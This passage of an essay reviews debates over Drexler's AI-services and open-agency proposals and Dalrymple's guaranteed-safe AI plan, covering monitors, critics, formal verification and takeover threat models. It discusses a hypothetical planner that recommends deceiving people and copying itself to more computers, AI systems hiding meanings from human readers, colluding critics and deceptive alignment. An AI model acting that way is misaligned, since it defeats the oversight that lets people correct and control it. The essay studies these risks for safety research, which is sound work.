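They also disagreed about where to look for evidence. Ngo pointed out that humans are the only example of general intelligence, and that humans are agents with open-ended goals. Shah gave more weight to how people have developed earlier technologies. Ngo replied that none of those technologies had been a distributed system able to do every human task. One commenter questioned the comparison with evolution, arguing that evolution selected organisms for reproducing, which favours agents, whereas AI researchers select programs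 for making money or impressing other researchers. If services do that better, the commenter argued, the same kind of search will produce services.

The economist Robin Hanson defended Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). According to Hanson, Drexler and his critics agree that it is easier to see and control what passes between services than what happens inside them, but disagree about how large the natural units, or "lumps", will be. Economists have studied the same question about firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not become huge. A firm tends to make what needs close coordination with its central decisions or is hard to specify in a contract, and it does better to buy the rest. Hanson thought that people make the same mistake about software by overestimating how easy it is to build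 large systems without much structure.

Hanson's comparison gives a reason to doubt that everything will merge into one system. But it also helps explain Ngo's essay example, since forming an overall view of a subject needs close coordination and nobody could specify it in a contract. Hanson also says that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, but this doesn't quite answer Ngo, who accepted the structure and doubted only that people would understand it.

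### The period of unopposed preparation

In section 32 of the report, Drexler argues that the world could be ready by the time somebody builds an AGI agent. Superintelligent services would first compete to design attacks and defences in simulations, which could be biased in the attackers' favour while the defenders got far greater resources. People would then deploy the best defences, along with surveillance of dangerous physical capabilities, before any hostile agent existed. Bostrom's idea of a "superpower" requires that nobody else have a comparable ability, so superintelligence alone would not give an agent a superpower in a prepared world. Drexler admits that this is an abstract sketch, and calls the crucial stage "unopposed preparation".

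Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned whether there would be enough time for this preparation. As soon as superintelligent services exist, somebody could connect a few of them to make an agent, or use them to design one. Drexler argues that the services can come before the agent, but his plan works only if they come well before it. Dai also thought Drexler had overlooked a motive for building AGI agents when he said they offer no compelling value. If an agent could take over the world before the defences were ready, some people would have a compelling reason to build it quickly.

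Shah guessed that Drexler would deny this and argue that an agent would be little more capable than the services around it. Dai asked why, in that case, Drexler had written a whole section on defending the world against agents. If agents were no more capable than people with services, Dai argued, ordinary policing and military defence should be enough. Shah thought Drexler had added the section in reply to people, including Shah himself, who kept telling Drexler that agents would outperform services.

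Drexler expects a delay because he thinks AGI agents need conceptual breakthroughs and services do not. Dai didn't see why agents would need them. He read most of the relevant sections as showing only that agents won't come before services, not that agents will be hard to build once the services exist.

### A planner and an executor

Shah tried to defend the delay with an example. Existing methods produced systems that optimize over a limited time, and nobody quite knew how to make one that plans for the very long term. But people can divide a long task between two services. A planner thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and an executor takes the unfinished plan and carries out the next step. Each service is bounded, but together they are generally intelligent. Shah at first claimed that the combination would still not seek resources or self-preservation as an instrumental goal.

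Dai asked what would happen if somebody told the planner to cure cancer. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that it compares two plans. The first works openly and has a 60 percent chance of success, because people might object and stop it. The second begins by deceiving those people and copying the software to more computers, which raises the chance to 80 percent. A planner that scores plans by their chance of success will choose the second, even though it gains nothing itself, since it stops after an hour. The executor then carries out the deception one step at a time. The hour limits how long the planner computes, but not how far ahead the plan reaches or what it uses along the way.

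Shah conceded that he had "said the wrong thing". The dangerous subgoals had only moved "one level up", out of the service and into the plan. An earlier post, *Tools want to become agents*, explains how naturally this can happen. If people ask a tool for the best plan within their resources, the tool is itself one of those resources. It may be the most effective one, so the best plan may well use it as an agent.

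Shah still felt that subgoals in a plan were easier to deal with, though he found it hard to say why. The best reason in the exchange is that people can read a plan before anyone carries it out, and can use a model of human approval to check it. An opaque agent may have no separate plan to read. But Dai imagined someone in a hurry removing the part of the planner that makes plans readable, and having it write them for machines instead. That would remove the protection, even though both services would be as bounded as before. Dai concluded that it mattered much more whether the services were "corrigible", meaning that they let people correct them, than whether they were services.

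Shah also suspected that Drexler would not call this pair an AGI agent, because nobody has trained the whole system toward one lasting goal and its aim depends on the request. He admitted that this did not clearly solve any major problem. He agreed with Dai that the ease of building an agent from services was a crux, and that Drexler's arguments on it were not strong enough to convince everyone.

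McCluskey's partial answer in *Drexler on AI Risk* was that the services open to the public might not be enough to make an agent. A self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover don't combine into anything dangerous without a strategic planner, and the planner's owners would probably restrict access to it. This answer holds only if fairly responsible organizations are well ahead of everybody else, which McCluskey considered plausible but also one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. He was more worried because Drexler estimates elsewhere in the report that existing supercomputers already had about as much raw computing power as a human brain. If so, a poorly funded start-up might be able to gamble on building an agent.

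An agent could also appear without anyone assembling it. Shah described a case in which powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment produces a long-term planner, because nothing else does well there. Alexander worried that agents might be easier than services to "evolve" in simulated worlds, and that their designers might not recognize them as agents. Drexler discusses such training in section 7. He argues that human-like skills need not bring human-like goals, but concedes that the training carries its own risks.

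Shah thought that Drexler's distinction between learning and competence gave little protection here. A system that planned to engineer a pandemic could learn genetics from textbooks and wait to act until it was confident that the plan would work. Developers who expected it to try and fail first might therefore not notice that it was learning to do something dangerous.

### Which services come first

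Dai had another objection that doesn't depend on agents. He argued that a service that designs a weapon or solves a technical problem can be narrow, while many of the services that would reduce risk, such as one that predicts how a new technology will disrupt society, seem to need general reasoning. The dangerous services will therefore probably arrive first. Dai concluded that a world of services would be quite unsafe and hard to make safe. He thought AGI agents were also very unsafe by default, but that enough research could perhaps make them safe. He opposed any push for Drexler's model until people understood the matter better. Ngo's critique had originally ended by recommending work to make services more competitive, but he withdrew the recommendation because he found Dai's objection convincing enough.

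Alexander's review also describes a related concern, raised earlier by the researcher Paul Christiano, that it will be easier for AI to pursue measurable goals, such as clicks or profits, than vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. Even if both kinds of service appeared at the same time, the services with measurable goals would work better.

Shah was more hopeful. Drexler's model already relies on services that test other services and look for faults in their plans, and Shah thought it would be fairly easy to add some that assess how disruptive a technology will be or which options a plan would close off. Dai asked how anyone would build them, since there is little data on how societies respond to radically new technologies, and a narrow system could easily miss what is new about the next one. A general reasoner might manage it, but such a system could replace many of the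 separate services, and by then the world would have moved past Drexler's model. Shah answered that he had no detailed account and was relying on the broad trend of AI performing more and more complex tasks.

That trend gives no reason to expect the protective services to arrive in time. Drexler's best answer, in section 32, is that people should develop defences selectively before they need them. This assumes that people can choose the order in which services arrive. But they can choose only among services they know how to build, and Dai's point was that the most useful protections may be among the last they learn to build.

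### Chief executives and strategic decisions

The remaining danger is that people keep their services but stop making the decisions. Drexler argues in section 27 that competition gives them little reason to stop. He accepts that AI will take over tactical decisions where speed matters, as in missile defence and financial trading. But strategic plans extend over months or years, so quality matters more than speed. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. A leader in a hurry could scan the list and make a "quick, gut choice". Strategies can also allow for fast responses in advance. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but the strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

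Gwern makes an economic argument for the opposite conclusion, starting from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose analysts spend 99 hours on a proposal and a manager spends one hour approving it. Removing the manager saves 1 percent of the time, but it saves half once an AI can do the analysis in an hour.

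But the relevant total includes the time it takes to carry out the decision. If the proposed factory will take two years to build, the manager's hour still hardly matters. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument about trading, where the action is almost instant, but a weak one about most of the decisions Drexler calls strategic. McCluskey considered a case in between, in which people had to check every part of a plan to cure cancer and the cure might come hours or months later than an agent's would. He expected most people to accept the delay, but found the example "close enough to be unsettling".

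People may also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves, and later they chose among the programs' suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, more and more games were decided by the human partner's mistakes, including mouse slips. Drexler could reply that everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, while strategic decisions also depend on what people want. He sees growing risk and little benefit in handing those decisions to a machine whose goals may differ from theirs.

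Ngo chose an example closer to chess, a company's chief executive. The job has fairly clear measures of success, such as the share price, and is mostly thinking. Ngo argues that the company has no reason to keep an executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and somebody may well give it an unbounded goal like maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats.

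Shah expected people to stay in charge of nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped to cure cancer and end global poverty. He compared this to how he used Google Maps, following almost every instruction but checking that the route didn't use a closed road. He thought an executive could check an AI's plan in the same way without slowing the company much. Ngo replied that such a person would no longer be an executive, because the AI would be running the company and the human would be like a board of directors, ready to stop it. Shah thought even this was significant control compared with what people would have over a superintelligent agent pursuing a long-term goal.

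By this point the two were largely describing the same arrangement but disagreed about how safe it was. Section 27 makes a good case that people can keep formal authority while giving up little. The argument from speed doesn't settle whether they can still judge what they approve. Competition could also produce agents without first removing people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since written, in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. McCluskey had suggested in 2019 that such a change could serve as a fire alarm, because if developers needed to give their systems broad goals to compete, experts would know that the risk was high and that something was wrong with Drexler's model.

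### Where to put the effort

Ngo accepted that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and that services were much less likely than agents to cause a catastrophe. He saw this as a reason to work on agents, since cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5 percent risk by nine tenths removes only four and a half. He expected unified agents to overtake services eventually, and didn't trust the world to coordinate well enough to prevent them. He was less sure of this conclusion than of his other claims.

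Shah replied that the order still mattered, because if services came first, people could use them to confine or supervise the agents that came later. When Ngo asked how likely it was that services would be powerful enough and global coordination good enough for this, Shah said perhaps 5 percent, and called the number "completely made up". But he thought Drexler's model could deserve more work without being the likeliest future. By his count, one person was working on it, and tens to hundreds were working on agents.

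## Open agency: separating planning, judging and acting

Drexler's critics had asked what would become of a system of services once a single broad model could do most of the work, and such models existed by the time he returned to the question. In *The Open Agency Model*, posted in February 2023, he starts from large language models, then the nearest thing to AGI. A model trained only to predict text does not seek a goal. It turns a prompt and a random-number seed into a piece of writing. Changing the seed changes the result, and users throw most of the results away. Drexler thought such models were natural planners because they learn a good deal about how the world works by learning to predict text, and can write many plans for the same goal without being committed to any of them.

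The open agency model turns this observation into a procedure in which diverse models propose plans, other systems criticize and compare them, and people choose. Agents with limited tasks then carry out the plan in small steps, while monitors check the results. An "agency" resembles an organization more than a person, and it is open because its plans are visible instead of hidden inside one system.

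### A factory, from prompt to revision

Drexler mentions building a factory as a task that suits the model but does not develop the example, so the details here are only an illustration. Suppose a company wants to make heat pumps. Its managers write a prompt that specifies 200,000 pumps a year, production within three years, a cost of at most $300 million, and compliance with local limits on noise and water. The prompt also includes drawings of a factory they admire. The managers can change the goal by editing the prompt.

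Several planning models then produce forty plans. One would convert a disused car plant, and another would build in stages and buy the compressors from a supplier. At this point the plans are only documents. Separate AI systems, called critics, review them. One rechecks the cost estimates, one checks planning law, and one looks for ways the project could fail or serve some undeclared purpose. Drexler wants the critics to be diverse and independent, and considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. The critics narrow the forty plans to three and set out the trade-offs. The managers question them and pick the car plant.

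Other systems carry out the plan. One negotiates the purchase, one designs the production line and one orders machinery, each with its own schedule and budget. These systems are agents, but each has a small goal with a definite end. Monitors track the work. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler lists budgets, milestones and regulatory compliance among the things to monitor. Four months in, a survey finds that the floor cannot carry the presses and that strengthening it would cost $25 million. The monitors report this, the managers change the prompt, and the planners write new plans for the rest of the project, which continues despite the loss of four months of work.

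Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for driving a car or playing a board game, where decisions come quickly and one person could do the whole job. But a factory needs many skills over several years, and he thinks merging the planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would be costly, and that any gain in simplicity "would be illusory".

One commenter on the post doubted that choosing among plans contributes much, because picking one of N proposals conveys at most log₂ N bits of information about what the chooser wants. A choice among the forty plans in the example would convey about five bits. Even if people could read four billion proposals, their choice would convey only 32 bits, while a serious plan contains kilobytes. The commenter suggested comparing proposals two at a time and feeding each answer back to the planner, so that the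 information adds up. The calculation leaves out the prompt, which gives the planners far more information than the final choice does, and Drexler's procedure already includes revision. But the calculation still shows that the models would determine nearly all the details of any plan, and that people could check only a few of them.

### Four problems in a new setting

Drexler contrasts agents and agencies on four standard problems in AI safety. Another commenter, who wanted a more technically rigorous comparison, responded to him on each problem.

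On corrigibility, Drexler argues that an agent may defend its goal against change, while a planning model receives its goal as a prompt. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* goes further and calls corrigibility "inherent, not a challenge", because any sensible plan includes provisions for revising it. This is convincing for the planners, which have nothing to defend. The commenter replied that systems with many parts, such as corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies, can still be very hard to redirect.

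An agent's plans may also stay inside it, where nobody can read them. In an agency, one system writes the plan and others act on it, so the plan has to exist outside the planner. The commenter expected any sensible single-agent design to write out its plans too, and thought that in both cases people would also need to examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception. Under a later post, someone else warned that AI systems talking to each other in English would learn to hide meanings that human readers miss. Drexler agreed that ordinary language does not guarantee that people can understand the messages. He would accept obscure communication among the systems that develop a proposal as long as the proposal itself is clear, because the proposal has to end in concrete actions. An order for forty tonnes of steel is easy to check, but it is harder to detect a plan that does harm only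 through a combination of ordinary-looking orders. Tool AI already had this problem.

The third problem is power seeking. An open-ended goal can give an agent reason to gather power in secret, while the tasks in an agency have limits on time and money. The commenter saw no reason developers couldn't put the same limits on a single agent. If so, much of the safety comes from the limits and doesn't require dividing the work into roles. Another commenter asked about tasks meant to gain resources or influence, such as marketing or writing a political party's messages. An agency could do these on time and within budget and still make whoever wrote the prompt more powerful. Drexler says that people must prepare for dangerous agents under human direction, and that doing so may take more cooperation than they can easily achieve.

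Finally, people may get only one chance to set a dominant agent's goals, whereas they keep developing and directing the systems in an agency. The commenter thought people might equally have only one chance to deploy a generally intelligent agency. Drexler's answer has to be that the agency's failures will be small enough to survive. In *Role Architectures* (2023), he calls this fault tolerance arguably the most crucial part of the approach. If little depends on any one proposal, evaluation or action, people can use models that usually do roughly what they want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

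### One model in every role

The 2019 report relied heavily on differences in what its components knew and could do. In 2023 Drexler added a note clarifying that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The open-agency model describes roles and the relationships between them, and a single, arbitrarily capable AI model could fill every role. In the factory example, the same AI model could write the plans, criticize them and order the steel.

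*Role Architectures*, which Drexler posted five weeks later, explains how this would work with language models. A different prompt may be enough to turn a planner into a critic if the two roles are similar. For roles that differ more, developers can train the model further for each one and spread the cost over many copies. Extra checks require computing time rather than paid staff. The model can also help decide how to divide the work into roles. Drexler used "LLMs" as a placeholder for future systems, such as GPT-5 and GPT-6 with other tools attached.

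Drexler also gave this as his answer to the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple, general methods of machine learning have repeatedly beaten elaborate ones. He accepts the lesson for designing and training models but denies that it applies to using them. In his words, "A universal model would not imply a universal prompt". Shah had expected integrated training to win, and Drexler can now agree, since the structure he cares about lies outside the model. His reply is weaker if developers train a model on whole projects from start to finish, because the model would then learn the workflow, and the lesson might apply to that too.

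The change removes one half of Ngo's dilemma, the difficulty of combining weak services into something competitive, but it makes the other half harder. Suppose each critic misses a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If three critics err independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand (0.1³). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance stays close to one in ten. Drexler himself lists similarity among the systems as a condition that makes collusion easier. He asks for diverse critics, but different prompts alone may not provide much diversity.

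Another version of this worry came up under Dalrymple's post on his architecture, as an objection that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was expected to make. The objection was that dividing a system into services would either lose what makes it intelligent or leave one part so capable that the whole alignment problem reappears there. Drexler replied that his argument against collusion never assumed that the parts have limited intelligence. That is true, but it means his case for safety now depends on how the parts are arranged and on the limits people put on each task.

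Some of those limits concern memory. Drexler recommends running a model in separate episodes, so that each task starts from the same fixed state and nothing carries over. Writing a long-term plan can itself be a short task. Some work needs lasting memory, such as a growing library of engineering designs. He suggests storing it in a form that people can inspect, though he does not know how much this would reduce capability. Models can also gain memory by accident. In a footnote, he imagines companies whose models read the internet while users post the models' outputs online, where the same models later read them.

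Running a model in separate episodes does not resolve Wei Dai's concern that a planner might recommend deception, because a model that forgets everything afterwards can still write such a plan. The critics and human choosers in Drexler's design have to catch it.

Drexler describes language models as the best case for safety because they offer strong abilities without goals of their own, and as the worst case because they so readily act out goals from their training data, which includes many stories of AIs trying to take over the world. He also notes that training on people's ratings, which companies use to turn a text predictor into an assistant, could create strong preferences in the model. His claim that language models have no goals is therefore better supported for the raw predictor than for the products people use. Still, he thinks good behaviour is much easier to get in a narrow role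 with known inputs than in a public chatbot that anyone can try to manipulate.

### What AI systems want

Drexler has developed the position since 2024 in *AI Prospects*, a series of essays on Substack. He has changed the name from "open agency" to "AI Agency Architecture" and "Structured Agency Architecture", but the procedure is nearly the same. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he says the idea is so general that it should not need a name.

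That essay, from January 2025, gives the political side of the argument. Drexler writes that guaranteeing the good behaviour of a superintelligent entity is unnecessary, because people can get the same capabilities from an agency, and insufficient, because somebody careless or malicious could still build a dangerous system. He still considers progress on alignment extremely important, partly because it makes AI more useful for defence. But he rejects the claim that nobody can use advanced AI without a breakthrough in alignment, along with the calls for restrictions on AI that depend on that claim.

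In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that people expect capable systems to have goals of their own because every intelligence they know came from evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that fails to preserve itself leaves no descendants, so the drive to survive comes before everything else. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's parameters to do better on tasks, and researchers keep the designs, data and training methods that produce useful systems. Neither step rewards a system for continuing to exist. The result by default, he argues, is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role.

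Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals. People bred dogs and cattle to be useful and docile, which often left them less able to live in the wild. The comparison also illustrates the danger that worries him most, AI that becomes extremely good at giving people what they appear to want. Social media already does this when it maximizes attention, and such systems can do harm without rebelling.

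The argument explains why a survival instinct need not come with intelligence, but Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence rests on lasting goals, not instinct. Drexler accepts that case and replies that whether a system pursues such a goal depends on how people design and use it. He lists several ways a system could come to do so, including reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of human behaviour and economic pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" and thinks training methods and governance can deal with it. In a later essay, he concedes that the title of this essay leaves out important qualifiers.

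That later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, draws together 27 articles. Drexler had the AI model Claude identify and summarize their core ideas, then directed the revisions and edited the result. He treats intelligence as a resource that people can direct through organized work, and calls the prospect "steerable superintelligence". He cites human institutions as a precedent. A space agency can get a spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody there understands the whole mission and no single agent controls it. He also notes that developers increasingly build systems from many components, and he sees the popularity of "agentic" workflows as a way of organizing tasks, not a step toward machines with their own aims.

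Some of the essay's claims are too strong. Drexler writes that bounded tasks "don't engender convergent instrumental goals", but Dai's planner had a bounded task and still had an incentive to recommend deception. Drexler's list of remaining risks includes deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because that serves some other goal, and he describes it as an engineering and governance problem. But if one model fills every role, deceptive alignment could affect the planners, critics and monitors at once.

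Drexler is more cautious in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, where he says that a structured agency deals with some failures, reduces others and leaves some untouched. He also notes that the essay does not describe in detail how such organizations would work at different scales. A LessWrong reader complained that Drexler's *AI Prospects: Understanding Options in a Hypercapable World* offered "vague big metaphors" with no mechanism behind them.

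### Organizations that drift

The commenter who answered Drexler's four contrasts objected more generally that a system made of many parts has properties that none of the parts has. Even if every component were perfectly aligned, the whole could move in a direction nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. Similarly, in the tragedy of the commons, each person's reasonable use of a shared resource adds up to its ruin.

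Another commenter suggested pressure for a larger budget as a mechanism. Suppose the heat-pump company runs dozens of projects a year. Planning models that predict greater benefits win more approvals, larger projects produce more training data, and the company copies the set-ups that seem to succeed. After ten years the agency might strongly favour expansion, although no manager or model had expansion as a goal. The monitors would have little to report, since each project kept to its budget.

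Somebody replied that there is also strong pressure toward honesty, because the systems leave records and people will stop using a model they catch lying. The commenter answered that this missed the point, because the worry was about the system as a whole and remained even if no individual model ever lied.

Drexler recognizes that selection can shape AI without anyone intending it. In *Role Architectures*, he writes that people will keep and spread systems whose results appeal to them, which amounts to an incentive for those systems to influence the world. This applies at least as well to whole agencies as to the AI models he discusses. His main safeguards are competition, independent critics and people who can change the goal. These work well against a bad plan or a dishonest component, but stopping slow drift also requires someone to compare what the agency does now with what its founders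 wanted, and to be willing to change it. Human organizations are often bad at this, so they are a less reassuring precedent for control than for competence, which is what Drexler uses them to support.

The objection shows that separating the roles is not enough to keep an organization under control. A single agent would not necessarily be safer, though, because its goals might also be wrong or change over time.

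### When people will want agents

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has followed Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade, warmly recommends it in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He also lists questions on which Drexler says little, including when people would want agents even if powerful non-agentic systems were available, how a world of such systems might go badly wrong, and what happens if only a few companies can afford the largest models.

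In the comments on the 2023 post, one reader doubted that an agency with so many human steps could act fast enough to stop a hostile AI or be cheap enough for most uses. Another replied that it could run in real time if AI models judged the plans on people's behalf. This second reader guessed that all the cross-checking would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware, and thought companies would pay for it where mistakes could bankrupt them. The first reader dropped part of the objection on hearing that people need not approve every decision. But in Drexler's own version people make the choices, so speeding up the agency this way removes one of its main protections.

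A third reader asked how often we should expect to see systems like AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model prompt itself in a loop until it finishes a job. AutoGPT uses the same kind of model as Drexler's planners but sometimes behaves like a single agent. Drexler only briefly explains why people build such systems. When Microsoft researchers suggested giving language models "agency and intrinsic motivation", he guessed in a footnote that the reason might be tradition, bragging rights or "perhaps just because". His explanation omits the ordinary reason Gwern and Ngo had given, that a customer may prefer a system that does the whole job.

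*Decomposing Agency*, which grew out of Cotton-Barratt's engagement with Drexler's ideas, divides agency into goals, awareness of the situation, planning and the capacity to act. These can be located in different places, as they already are in human organizations. A commenter agreed but expected parts from different sources to work together less well than parts that had developed together, citing bureaucracies as evidence. The size of that loss will partly determine how many people choose agents instead.

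Cotton-Barratt adds that Drexler wants readers to see how people could build AI, and is not quite predicting how they will or prescribing how they should. The 2019 report went further and forecast that broad services would come before general agents. The later position is easier to defend because the spread of agents would not refute a claim about what is possible, but it gives less reason to expect that anyone will choose the safer option.

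### Two proposals with nearly the same name

Accounts differ on whether Drexler's model or Dalrymple's architecture came first. LessWrong's page on the *Open Agency Architecture* credits both men, among others, and dates Dalrymple's post to 20 December 2022 and Drexler's to 22 February 2023. Dalrymple therefore published first, but the dates don't show who had the idea first. Dalrymple was already drawing on Drexler's arguments about collusion, and a commenter on Drexler's post mentions that Drexler had presented the model in person, but not when.

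Like Drexler's model, Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* separates learning about the world and about people's wishes from planning, and planning from action. Drexler relies mainly on noticing mistakes while they are still small. AI critics and people judge the plans, and managers can reconsider after each step. Dalrymple relies mainly on ruling out the worst mistakes before deployment, by having software prove limits on how an AI's policy would perform in a mathematical model of the world. He suggests that the top-level policy might run for some decades and hand short tasks to other systems. In March 2024 he stopped using "OAA" as a proper name, though he still considered his later programme, Safeguarded AI, to be an open agency architecture.

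## Guaranteed safe AI: checking plans and policies against a formal model

Dalrymple's proposal relies on the difference between knowing the rules of a game and knowing how to win it. A beginner can learn the rules of Go in an afternoon, but nobody fully understands how the best programs choose their moves. Dalrymple expects that people could likewise jointly understand a scientific model of the world, even if they could never understand the policy an AI finds by planning inside it. He would therefore have people study the model and a list of outcomes the AI must not cause, and have software check the policy against both.

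The AI that Dalrymple had in mind in 2022 would have the single, very large job of helping people "end the acute risk period", the time in which somebody could cause a catastrophe with advanced AI, without itself creating a worse danger. He cites MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, as a precedent for separating the model from the planning. He guessed that MuZero could still beat GPT-4 at Go. This suggests that such a design can perform well, but nobody trained MuZero's model to be understandable. Dalrymple admits that this part of his plan is more speculative.

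### From a model of the world to a deployed policy

Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie give the fullest account of the original plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread. To illustrate the plan's stages, suppose a company wants an AI to balance a region's electricity supply.

The first step is to build the world model. Language models close to general intelligence read the engineering literature and draft equations for power lines, batteries, weather and demand. Engineers review each change, much as programmers review code, and a version-control system records who has approved what and where the experts disagree. Some AI systems look for scenarios that the model allows but that an engineer would find very surprising, since these may reveal mistakes.

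People also have to agree on a safety specification, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. AI systems called elicitors help them express their wishes in the language of the model. The elicitors then look for scenarios that satisfy every stated wish but people would hate. For example, if the company has ruled out blackouts but forgotten to limit prices, an elicitor might describe a grid that never fails but bankrupts its customers.

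Another AI then uses reinforcement learning inside the model to search for a policy. A simulator gives it pessimistic scenarios, in which the uncertain parts of the model turn out badly. The search produces several policies, because different groups want different things. A "bargaining solver" picks a policy that nobody could improve for one group without making it worse for another. The groups compare the likely results with what would happen without the AI, and decide whether to go ahead. People still have to decide whose wishes count and by how much. Kolly and Segerie mention countries, religions, companies and future generations as possible parties, and expect the politics to be hard.

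A separate program, the verifier, has to prove that the policy meets the specification, so nobody needs to trust the AI that found the policy. The verifier can do this by branch and bound, which divides the possible situations into regions and calculates an upper limit on the danger in each. It sets aside the regions where the limit is low enough and divides the others again, until no regions are left or it finds a real failure. An AI can suggest where to divide. A bad suggestion slows the check but cannot make an unsafe region pass.

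Finally, the company deploys the policy. In the full plan, a top-level policy writes goals for narrower agents, which handle the details. Each has a time limit, and Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow agent. An agent that runs past its limit gets negative reward, so it does better by stopping. The limit acts as a shutdown timer, but it doesn't let people shut an agent down on demand. If something goes wrong, people can delete the policy and repeat the earlier stages.

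This procedure could guard against Wei Dai's planner, which recommended deceiving people to raise its chance of curing cancer, better than a human reviewing plans could. The verifier would reject the plan even if each step looked innocent, as long as the model predicted the deception and the specification ruled it out, but both conditions are hard to meet.

### Enough science and enough ethics

Dalrymple stated these conditions as hypotheses. The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that AI can help build a sufficiently accurate world model that people collectively understand as well as they understand existing science. The model would not have to include everything. If it could not predict the result of a risky physics experiment, the verifier could not prove the experiment safe, and the AI would not be allowed to run it. Kolly and Segerie think the model could start at quantum chemistry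 and work upward. They compare the result to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, *Grand Theft Auto* and *Kerbal Space Program*. Dalrymple expected the model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which a later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found very implausible.

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis concerns the specification. It holds that people can protect humanity from AI without first writing down everything they value. Dalrymple proposes a set of scores for any stretch of future history, each of them zero or negative, where zero means that nothing has gone wrong in that respect. The hypothesis is that people can find scores they understand, that an AI can keep near zero, and that make human survival very likely when it does. He was looking for a property Q that fits into this chain:

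all principles people would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

Q can be much simpler than the principles on the left. Dalrymple compares this to protecting your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, which requires no knowledge of music. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water.

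He hoped to build Q from "boundaries", an idea that the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had been trying to formalize. A living thing has a layer, such as a cell membrane or a person's skin and senses, through which everything that affects it must pass. In statistics such a layer is a Markov blanket. If B is the state of the layer, I the state of the inside and O the state of the outside, then

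P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B).

Once you know the state of the boundary, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. A knife or a virus breaks through the boundary, so an AI required to preserve boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics. Cancer grows inside the boundary, and Dalrymple thought such an AI probably couldn't be used to cure it, because treatment would conflict with preserving the boundary.

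*Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes an earlier version of this idea from Dalrymple, a "night watchman" AI that guarantees everyone's basic security and does nothing else. The AI's score is the score of the citizen whose boundaries have been damaged most. If one person is at −5 and everyone else is at zero, the AI's score is −5, so it cannot make up for harming one person by helping a billion others.

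Boundaries are easier to apply to physical attacks than to manipulation, because manipulation reaches people through their eyes and ears, as ordinary conversation does. This matters because Kolly and Segerie mention a very persuasive chatbot as one possible way of ending the acute risk period. They also point out that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding a specification that would keep people safe for a few weeks, and that relying on a partial one for decades could be risky.

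One reader questioned the value of a formal specification, since people are bad at judging even a few hundred lines of formal text. Dalrymple replied that informal judgment is inconsistent too, and that societies have reduced harm by writing laws with increasingly clear boundaries. He also cited Google's codebase, saying that at least three people have reviewed each of its several billion lines.

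Dalrymple believed that if any of his hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, and the plan would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". His argument is convincing for the verifier, since nobody deploys the policy without a proof, but less convincing for the specification. If the specification omits an important harm, the proof can still succeed, and only the elicitors and the human reviewers are likely to notice the omission.

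### The guarantee

A proof about a single probability distribution would be worth little if the evidence didn't support that distribution. Dalrymple therefore uses a credal set, a set of distributions that the evidence leaves open. He borrows the mathematics partly from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions under this kind of uncertainty developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. For a policy π, a credal set C and a chosen limit δ, the guarantee is

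max P(harm | π) ≤ δ, taking the maximum over all P in C.

The probability of harm must not exceed the limit under any distribution in the set. The set is convex, so it also contains every mixture of its members. These mixtures don't affect whether the limit is met, because the probability of harm under a mixture is a weighted average of the probabilities under its parts and can't exceed the highest of them.

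Suppose that the electricity company defines harm as a blackout at a hospital. Engineers put the chance of one at between 0.001 and 0.003 per day, and the days are independent. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one blackout is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

which is about 9.5 percent for p = 0.001 and about 26 percent for p = 0.003. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would report the average, about 18 percent. The guarantee has to use 26 percent. If the company wants a limit of 1 percent, the upper end of the range must come down to about 0.0001 per day, a thirtieth of its present value. Better measurements could achieve this only if the true rate is already that low. Otherwise the company needs a safer policy.

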